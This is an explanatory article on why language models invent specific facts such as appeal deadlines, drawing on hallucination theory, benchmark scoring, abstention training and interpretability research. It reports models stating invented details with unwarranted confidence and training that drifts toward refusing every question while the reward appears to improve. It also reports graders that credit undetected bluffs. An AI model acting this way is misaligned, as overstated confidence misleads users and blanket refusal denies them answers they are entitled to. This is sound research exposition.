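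These results are compatible if models favour whatever is typical of the context. Grades are often round, and people who want a number to look random avoid round ones. Appeal periods are commonly 30, 60 or 90 days, so a model that invents a deadline will probably choose one of those. This is an inference, but it would be easy to test by asking models about appeal deadlines at agencies that don't exist.

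Ansari's results also indicate that post-training can hide a lack of knowledge. All 15 models spread their probability less evenly after tuning. When Ansari supplied the start of the answer, the tuned version of one small Gemma model gave 17 a probability of 1.000 in the range from 1 to 30, though 17 was no better an answer than 16. If the same happens with deadlines, a chatbot could tell every user "30 days" without any information about the office, and asking it again would not reveal the problem.

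### One printed value and what follows from it

After the model calculates its probabilities, software chooses either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. With a random draw from the percentages above, half of users would see 30 days, a fifth would see 60, and a few would see 45. Each would see one number in a confidently worded sentence, and an answer of 30 would look the same whether its probability was 50% or 99.9%.

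Kalai and colleagues found this spread when they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen one date and no sign that another attempt would give a different one.

The chosen number then becomes part of the context for everything after it. If the chatbot has written "30 days" and the user's letter is dated March 3, the next sentence may well be "That means you have until April 2." This date is very likely given the 30, perhaps 95%, but its high probability reflects the arithmetic and is no evidence for the rule. The true deadline is March 24, so a user who posts the appeal on April 1 is eight days late. The answer now contains two precise details that agree with each other, and one of them is a correct calculation from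 an invented figure. (The patient Henry's adopted children had the same relation to his four-month marriage.)

Kalai and Vempala (2023) observe in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model will rarely retract what it is saying with something like "actually never mind, I have no idea", because its training text rarely contains such reversals. Other researchers call the accumulation of errors from an early mistake "snowballing".

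It is tempting to blame all this on writing one token at a time, since a model can commit itself to "You must appeal within" before it has a true way to finish. Kalai and Vempala accept that this may cause errors in practice, because real models have limited computing power. But they point out that it can't be the underlying statistical cause. The probability of any whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

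$$\hat p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th token and $\hat p$ is the model's probability. A system that predicted whole answers at once could assign them the same probabilities, and it would then invent deadlines just as often.

### The Is-It-Valid argument

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attribute invented details to the goal of pretraining. They prove that a model that predicts text well will generate some errors even if its training text contains none. The proof compares generating valid text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given text is valid, which they call "Is-It-Valid".

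We can divide all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of local appeal deadlines, into a set of valid texts, $\mathcal V$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal E$, containing $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ texts respectively. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that never produces an error. The model has learned its own distribution, $\hat p$, from a finite sample of that text. Its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that it generates a text in $\mathcal E$.

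For the judging task, half the test items come from $p$ and are therefore valid. The other half are errors picked from $\mathcal E$ at random, all equally likely. The model serves as the judge: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, and as an error otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

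$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts to which it assigns a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$ and how often those texts come up in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from errors that the judge accepts as valid. Each one makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the judging test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the judging errors.

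The judge can also reject a valid text because the model gives it too low a probability. Suppose such texts make up a share $q$ of the training distribution, and so $q/2$ of the judging test. If the model is well calibrated, low-probability texts also make up about $q$ of its own output. At most $|\mathcal V|$ of these texts can be valid, each with probability at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so valid ones account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of the output and the other low-probability texts must be errors.

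To test the inequality on the housing office example, suppose the deadline could be any number of days from 1 to 100 and the model gives each a probability of 1%. There are 99 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/99, just over 1%, and the judge rejects everything. It classifies the errors correctly but also rejects the true deadline, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ exactly one half. For questions, $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is 2/99 here because "21 days" and "I don't know" are both valid. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/99, or about 98%, and the actual rate is 99%.

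The argument depends on $\delta$ being small, and pretraining tends to make it so. Training minimises cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the text that actually occurred. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts it rated as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so a model that has reached a minimum has little mismatch left. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

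### Estimating what the model has not seen

To apply the inequality to deadlines, we need to know how many of them the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once in training. Their method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It uses the share of items so far that have appeared only once as an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

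Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages that each state a local appeal deadline, and 200 of them concern an office that no other passage mentions. If someone read all but one of the passages, the deadline in the remaining passage would be new to them in 200 of the 1,000 possible cases. The chance that a 1,001st passage contains a new deadline is therefore about 20%.

Kalai and Vempala first applied this estimate to language models, in a setting without questions or abstention. Their example was a sentence about Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich for lunch. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but when a system generates whole sentences like this one, most of them will be made up. The 2025 paper added questions and "I don't know" answers, and derived the earlier result as a special case of the Is-It-Valid inequality.

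The theorem holds under strong assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from equally likely candidates, and knowing the answers to other questions doesn't help. Each answer can be written in only one way. The training examples are independent and free of errors, although some may say "I don't know". Users ask questions with the same frequencies as in training.

Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\mathcal S$ the set of questions that exactly one example answers. The singleton rate is $\text{sr} = |\mathcal S|/N$, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. A sampling term, $s_N = (35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt N$, allows for bad luck in the sample. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

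$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - s_N - \delta$$

### Working through 1,000 deadlines

In the example, $N$ is 1,000 and $\mathcal S$ has 200 members, so the singleton rate is 0.2. In the short version of the theorem, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of questions wrong. The full version subtracts a sampling term, which is 2.4 for a collection this small, so the lower bound falls far below zero and guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala's original bound subtracts less for sampling, but the amount is 0.22, which is still more than the singleton rate.

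With 100 million passages and 20 million once-seen deadlines, the singleton rate is still 20%, but the sampling term shrinks to about 0.015. If every question has 99 wrong answers, the second term is 0.02, and the model's error rate must be at least 16.5% minus its miscalibration. If each question had only ten plausible wrong answers, the second term would be 0.2 and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors.

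The singleton rate is also easy to miscalculate, because the denominator is the number of passages, not the number of different deadlines. Suppose the collection covers 1,000 offices, of which 200 appear once and 800 appear five times each. The collection then has 4,200 passages, and the singleton rate is 200/4,200, or 4.8%.

The 200 once-seen deadlines indicate how many others the model has never seen, but they aren't the ones it gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every deadline in its training data, including the once-seen ones, and guesses at random about the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the lower bound can't be raised by much. Real models don't memorise everything they see once, which is a reason to expect more errors from them.

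Real deadlines, however, are not equally likely. If the table of percentages above is accurate, a model that guesses appeal periods in those proportions will be right about 31% of the time for offices whose deadlines it never learned. Those offices account for 20% of questions, so the model gives a false deadline in about 14% of all its answers. A model that always answers "30 days" for those offices would be right on half of these questions and give a false deadline in 10% of all its answers. In both cases, 20% of answers still contain a confabulated deadline, because the model has no basis for its guess even when the guess is correct.

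### Which procedural details are arbitrary

The theorem is about details that nobody could work out from other facts. A small office's appeal period, its filing fee and the name of the form it requires nearly fit that description. In the 2026 version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues suggest that facts in town meeting notes may often appear only once. Many local rules begin in such documents.

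Other procedural details follow from a rule that the model has probably seen many times. US general elections fall on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, which is November 3 in 2026. A county's voter registration deadline normally follows from state law. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and find no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. The once-seen bound therefore doesn't explain why Muse Spark put Election Day on November 4. A model that reasons step by step could have calculated the date, but it couldn't have worked out the housing office's 21 days that way.

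Many details are partly predictable. The fee for a copy of a birth certificate is more likely to be $20 than $2,000, and a state's agencies may share a standard appeal period. A model that has learned these patterns will make fewer errors than the theorem implies, and its wrong answers will be harder to spot because they are close to the truth.

The theorem doesn't cover details that are repeated frequently, but a model can still get them wrong. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, including catalogues, personal web pages and other works' references, yet chatbots became notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to "poor models", meaning that a neural network stores such facts less reliably than a database would.

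The argument largely doesn't cover outdated and misapplied rules. The theorem assumes that the world doesn't change and that the training text has no errors, so a model has no old deadlines to repeat. In the election tests, the most common identifiable fault was giving an old rule, so facts that appear only once in the training text can explain only part of what went wrong.

### Evidence from trained models

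Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper. Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlling how often each fact appeared in training.

The first experiments used very simple models that predict each item in a list from the item just before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Every adjacent pair of items that such a model generates comes from a real record, but the model can combine pairs from different records and produce a film that doesn't exist. As the share of records that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows the second share to be lower than the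 first because its bound subtracts miscalibration, and these models became less calibrated as once-seen records increased.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 made-up biographies, and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%, with little change in how accurately it recalled facts when prompted. The same treatment made the GPT-2 models worse, but they improved by 8% to 10% when the repetition came at the start of training.

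This is decent evidence that rare facts cause invention, and that calibration matters in the way the theory predicts. It says little about the size of the effect in a current chatbot, since the models were small and the facts artificial. (The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala themselves.)

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the bound is useful in practice because anyone with the training data could estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate by counting. Nobody seems to have published such a count for fees, deadlines or filing rules. It would need care, because developers remove duplicate pages from training data, so a rule that appeared on five copies of a page may appear only once in what is left.

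### Other accounts of the cause

A newer theorem puts less weight on calibration. *Innovation* (2026) starts from a model's innovation rate, the share of its statements that did not appear in training. Let $U$ be the set of unseen statements and $K$ a limit on how many statements are true. If no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the others, then with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$,

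$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\varepsilon\,|U|}\right)$$

If there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, then at least 90% of what the model adds to its training data is false. On this account, calibration leads to errors because it pushes a model to say new things, and a badly calibrated model that says new things will also make errors. But the assumption about unseen statements fits deadlines poorly, because "30 days" is a much better guess than "37 days".

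*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that hallucination is an inevitable result of the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. On this view, transformers are "coherence engines" that produce statistically plausible text and have no built-in way to tie a claim to evidence. If so, better training incentives would not be enough, and a model would need an outside check on its claims.

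The description fits the housing office example well, but the claim of inevitability seems too strong. Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't depend on transformers, so it would still apply to another design that predicted text equally well. Kalai and colleagues also give a simple counterexample, a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The critics' case is stronger for facts that appear many times in training and still come out wrong, because those errors do come from how the network stores and recalls facts.

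### How abstention escapes the bound

A model can avoid these errors entirely by declining to answer, and the lower bound accounts for this through $\delta$. Suppose the training text always states a deadline, and a model has memorised the deadlines behind 80% of questions. If it answers those and says "I don't know" to the other 20%, it makes no errors. But it gives "I don't know" a high probability for a fifth of questions, where the training text never says it. That makes $\delta$ 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate of 0.2 and brings the lower bound to zero. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, gives abstention as the reason hallucinations are not inevitable.

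To avoid inventing details, a model has to abstain on the particular questions that its training didn't cover. Adding more "I don't know" answers to the pretraining text would not teach it to do this. Kalai and colleagues show that the theorem's bound holds for any number of such answers. A person who writes "I don't know the deadline" is describing their own knowledge, but a model that imitates such sentences will produce them about as often as people do, whether or not its training included the deadline.

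Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but this makes it less calibrated in the sense used here. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing instead. The models in the GOV.UK test, for example, almost never abstained.

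## Why training rewards a precise guess

Most standard tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models still invent facts after post-training. Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, and this scoring gives developers a reason to prefer a model that guesses when it lacks the answer.

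Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero. The expected score of a guess is therefore the probability that it is correct, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining on average, and it scores better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Suppose two models each answer the same 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 300, the first model abstains, while the second guesses and gets 60 right. The second model scores 760 and the first scores 700, even though the second gave 240 false answers and the first gave none.

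Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, which developers use to compare models, and found that nine score answers this way. The nine include tests of expert-level science and software repair. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with made-up information. Ten benchmarks from 2025 are a small sample, though they were prominent.

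A few extra tests for hallucination may not offset the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem with a chatbot that begins too many replies with "Certainly". One test can fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas declining to answer lowers scores on almost all of them.

The argument is weakest in moving from tests to training. It shows which behaviour scores best, but not how much the scoring has changed any particular chatbot. More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts graded tasks and its high-scoring responses are made more likely. In a pilot experiment, *KARL* (2026) found that right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention, leaving a high rate of false answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes a similar point about models that search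 before answering: a right-or-wrong reward doesn't teach them when to abstain. If a search fails to find the housing office's appeal period, guessing still has a better expected score than admitting the search failed.

### One deadline under three scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, $t$, in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

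$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. An error costs 1 point when $t$ is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which seems to be a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to an appeal deadline of 30 days, 30% to 60 days, 20% to 90 days and 10% to 14 days, and that these probabilities are well calibrated. Its expected scores are:

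| Answer | Right-or-wrong scoring | $t$ = 0.5 | $t$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60 days | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 90 days | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 14 days | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"30 days" is the best guess in every column, but guessing beats abstaining only in the first. In the last column, the 60% of guesses that are wrong lose 3 points each, so the average score drops from 0.4 to -1.4. Guessing and abstaining score the same on average at a threshold of 0.4, where a wrong answer loses two thirds of a point.

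None of these scores measures the harm a wrong deadline could do to the person asking. Someone who is told "30 days" and uses all of them will be late only if the true limit is 14 days, a 10% chance. With "60 days" the chance of being late is 50%, and with "90 days" it is 80%. "14 days" scores worst in every column, but nobody who meets that deadline will be late. The most useful reply might be that the limit is uncertain and that the user should appeal within two weeks. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats all errors alike. They say a penalty based on likely harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the product and its users.

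Several Indian entrance exams have penalised wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and many tests for hallucination. But the hallucination tests have mostly left the penalty out of their instructions. No model is then best in general, because a high hidden penalty favours a cautious model and a low one favours a bold model. If the instructions state the threshold $t$, one model can adapt to each value. It should answer the deadline question when $t$ is 0.3 and abstain when $t$ is 0.5, and testers can check whether it does. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration", and they want to add thresholds to established benchmarks instead of creating more specialised tests.

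### Graders and raters who favour detail

When a model does answer, right-or-wrong scoring also favours precision. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a date that a model can narrow down only to autumn. "Sometime in autumn" may be true, but a grader that requires an exact date will give it no credit. If every day in autumn is equally likely, "September 30" has about a 1 in 91 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.011 instead of zero. Likewise, a model that has learned only that an appeal period is between two and four weeks will score better on average by guessing an exact number of days than by giving the range.

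This follows from the scoring rule and doesn't show how graders behave in practice. In the GOV.UK test, the models that wrote longer answers after seeing examples mostly scored higher, which is some indirect evidence about graders. But the extra claims may have been true, so the result shows a reward for detail but not necessarily for invention.

Rating instructions can have a similar effect. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the wording of the WildBench rubric, for example, but the wording doesn't show how many points a model gains by inventing something. WildBench also uses a language model as the rater, so the rubric isn't evidence of what human raters prefer.

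Raters who can't check a number cause a more serious problem, because they can defeat even a strict penalty. Suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points, but a rater notices only one wrong deadline in ten and marks the rest as correct. In the earlier example, "30 days" is wrong 60% of the time, so the rater penalises it in 6% of cases and gives it full credit in the other 94%. Its expected score is

$$0.94 - 0.06 \times 3 = 0.76$$

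An "I don't know" still scores zero. Abstaining would be the better choice only if the rater caught more than about 42% of the wrong deadlines.

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but the problem is real. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use language models as graders, which they warn may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. A human rater comparing two chatbot replies may also have no quick way to confirm a small county's appeal period. The rater can easily see which reply is more specific, so training on those ratings could teach a model to be specific whether or not it is right. The strength of this effect depends on how often raters check, which can't be determined from the scoring argument.

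### What developers say they want

Developers' own rules rank answers differently from right-or-wrong tests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A right-or-wrong test gives the last three the same score.

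OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, and the best reply in the deadline example depends on those gaps. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.8 and no answer 0. If a hedged wrong answer is worth −0.1 and a confident wrong one −0.5, the best reply is a hedged guess, such as "I think it's 30 days", with an expected value of 0.26. If the wrong answers are worth −1 and −2 instead, the hedged guess has an expected value of −0.28 and the model should abstain. Both sets of values fit the ranking. But OpenAI asks for more caution when a wrong answer could cause serious financial or physical harm, which would favour the second set for many deadlines.

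OpenAI also has a rule that a model uncertain about a quantity should use round figures and words such as "about", or give a range. In the example, a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100–150" are acceptable, but "127 species" is a violation. This is almost exactly a rule against confabulated specifics, but it helps less with deadlines, because an invented deadline is likely to be a round number already and "about 30 days" is poor guidance on a legal time limit.

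In another example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", meaning the fixed-length code that the MD5 program calculates from that word. The model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute the hash. OpenAI lists two bad replies, one hedged and one confident, and calls the confident one worse. Both give the hash of "hello", so strictly speaking the code is misapplied rather than invented.

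Too much hedging also counts as a fault. OpenAI lists it as a minor issue when a model writes "If I remember correctly" before the correct hash of "hello", because that hash is widely available online. This preference is sensible, but a grader who marks down hedging without first checking that the answer is right would push a model towards confident guesses. OpenAI's section on uncertainty is only a "guideline", a default that a user or a company building on the model can override, even implicitly.

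OpenAI has since revised these rules, announcing the current edition on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition is organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

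In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, the company asks Claude to be "calibrated". Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and avoid expressing "more or less confidence than it actually has". For invented deadlines, this clause matters more than the ban on lying, because a model can produce a false deadline without intending to deceive. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty if their purpose is to avoid controversy or placate someone. That wouldn't rule out "I don't know the limit, so check your letter", which clearly states what is missing.

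These documents describe goals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure the gap.

### What happens when training penalises errors

Several experiments in 2026 changed the reward instead of only the test. A common scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for an error. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose, written in terms of the penalty. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of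 3.

Rewarding abstention can reduce false answers considerably. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", the share of wrong answers from Qwen-3-4B fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and the model abstained on 41.0% of questions. It then answered about 49% of questions correctly, compared with at most 67.5% before, so it may have given up almost as many right answers as wrong ones. It still chose when to abstain better than chance, since dropping 41% of its answers at random would have left about 19% of the total wrong.

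The same reward made the other model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. It had almost never abstained at −0.5, a fairly small difference in reward.

More worryingly for procedural details, the method didn't reduce false answers to open-ended questions, where the model writes its own answer. Before this training, the model said "I don't know" so rarely that there were almost no such answers to reward. A question about an appeal deadline is usually open-ended, and the models in the GOV.UK test almost never abstained, so training them this way might run into the same problem.

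Once a model begins to abstain, training can make it abstain too often. *KARL* attributes this partly to a common technique that samples several answers to the same question and scores each relative to the others. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because the technique rescales the rewards within each group. The abstentions get a rescaled score of about 1.7 whether the penalty is 1 or 0.1. Early in training, when correct answers to hard questions are rare, groups like this dominate what the model learns about abstaining. If all eight attempts become abstentions, their rewards are identical and the model stops learning from that question.

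Che and colleagues describe a related failure in which a model can drift towards refusing everything if answering every question would lose points on average. Its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement while the model answered fewer and fewer questions. Training usually includes a second term that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, but under the conditions they analyse, its effect fades along with the reward signal.

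Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Penalise needless abstention. Without such a penalty, *Abstain-R1* (2026) got the best refusals on unanswerable questions but a sharp fall in accuracy on answerable ones. Adding the penalty recovered much of that accuracy, at some cost to the refusals.
- Adjust the reward for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, so abstaining earns 0.6 on a question the model gets right 40% of the time and 0.1 on one it gets right 90% of the time. It lowers the reward if the model starts refusing too often.
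- Separate the answer from the decision to show it. Che and colleagues propose training a model to give an answer and a confidence figure every time. After training, software withholds any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

The last approach depends on a scoring rule that rewards an accurate confidence figure. One such rule sets the penalty at the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the 30-day guess, which has a 40% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 40% and 0.49 if it states 90%. Training with this rule therefore doesn't reward overstated confidence, and an operator can choose a stricter threshold for filing deadlines than for opening hours.

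*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to follow a confidence threshold directly, much as Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests. An earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, needed a separately trained model for each penalty, while the newer one allows fine control over the threshold. Models trained with the newer method largely kept their general abilities across several benchmarks and model sizes. This suggests that the heavy losses in ability seen elsewhere can be avoided, though a model with a high threshold will still leave more questions unanswered.

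### Scores on a test that penalises wrong answers

Benchmarks have started to change too. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall of facts in fields including law, business and health. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for refusals. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it, so a model with equal numbers of each scores 0. Guessing therefore improves a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

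When the company launched the first version in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the results for version 1.1, released in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the newer one dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The real improvement is therefore probably larger than the difference in scores.

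Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 means that about 22% of its answers were wrong, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly two thirds of the time. The same figure for Gemini 4 Carbon is 11%. Combined with its net score, this implies that Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and gave partial answers or none to the rest. Which model looks better depends on the penalty:

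| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 | 59 |
| 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| 3 points | 2 | 45 |

The last row and Carbon's 59 are estimates from rounded figures, so they could be off by a few points. They also assume that the models would behave the same way under a different penalty, but a behaviourally calibrated model would abstain more often if its instructions specified a higher one. Even so, the ranking on ordinary accuracy reverses once the penalty for an error is slightly more than half a point.

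It isn't clear how much of the progress since 2025 comes from penalising errors. Models have also learned more facts, which raises the net score even if they handle questions they can't answer the same way as before, and the leaderboard doesn't show how developers trained them. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the progress, because the 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1 scored almost the same on its private questions as on its public ones.

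The company grades more strictly in its version of a legal benchmark from the AI company Harvey, where work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A model that invents a filing deadline could therefore get no credit for the whole task. But if one of the requirements is to state that deadline, leaving it out also loses credit, so guessing may still be the better choice.

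A model can also get a low hallucination rate mostly by refusing to answer. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the version 1.1 results, with wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. But it isn't among the top three on net score, so it can have answered no more than about 48% of questions correctly and must have given partial answers or none to around half. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

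## What a model's internal activity reveals about recall and invention

A model that has learned the housing office's 21-day limit and one that guesses it correctly will write the same sentence, so test scores don't reveal how a model arrived at its answer. Researchers who have a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it processes text, can look for a difference in its internal activity as it writes that sentence. They often find one, but it reflects whether the model recalled something from training more than whether the answer is true.

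### Activations, features and probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, each list has 2,048 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many unrelated purposes.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a set of many thousands:

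$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $d_j$ is the pattern for feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so most of the $a_j$ are zero for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. They can also add a multiple of $d_j$ to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering, and see whether the answer changes.

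To build a probe, researchers collect activations from answers they have already labeled, for example as invented or genuine, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model has information about a name. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" feature was active on three made-up names: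 the player Wilson Brown, the film *20 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they boosted the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer nearly all of them. Refusals became much rarer when they altered the model's weights to stop it using that feature. Boosting a "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

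The autoencoders learned their features from the model before it was post-trained, so the ability to recognise names seems to develop in pretraining. Post-training then seems to connect that ability to refusal.

### A default refusal and what switches it off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a related method and 30 million features (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When they gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked about Batkin in a chat, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

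In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features pushed the model towards the apology. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate this group, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal is the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball".

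Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. When they boosted the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features, it sometimes answered the question about Jordan with words such as "Hypothetical". But boosting the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make it refuse to answer about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers take this to mean they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are its successes.

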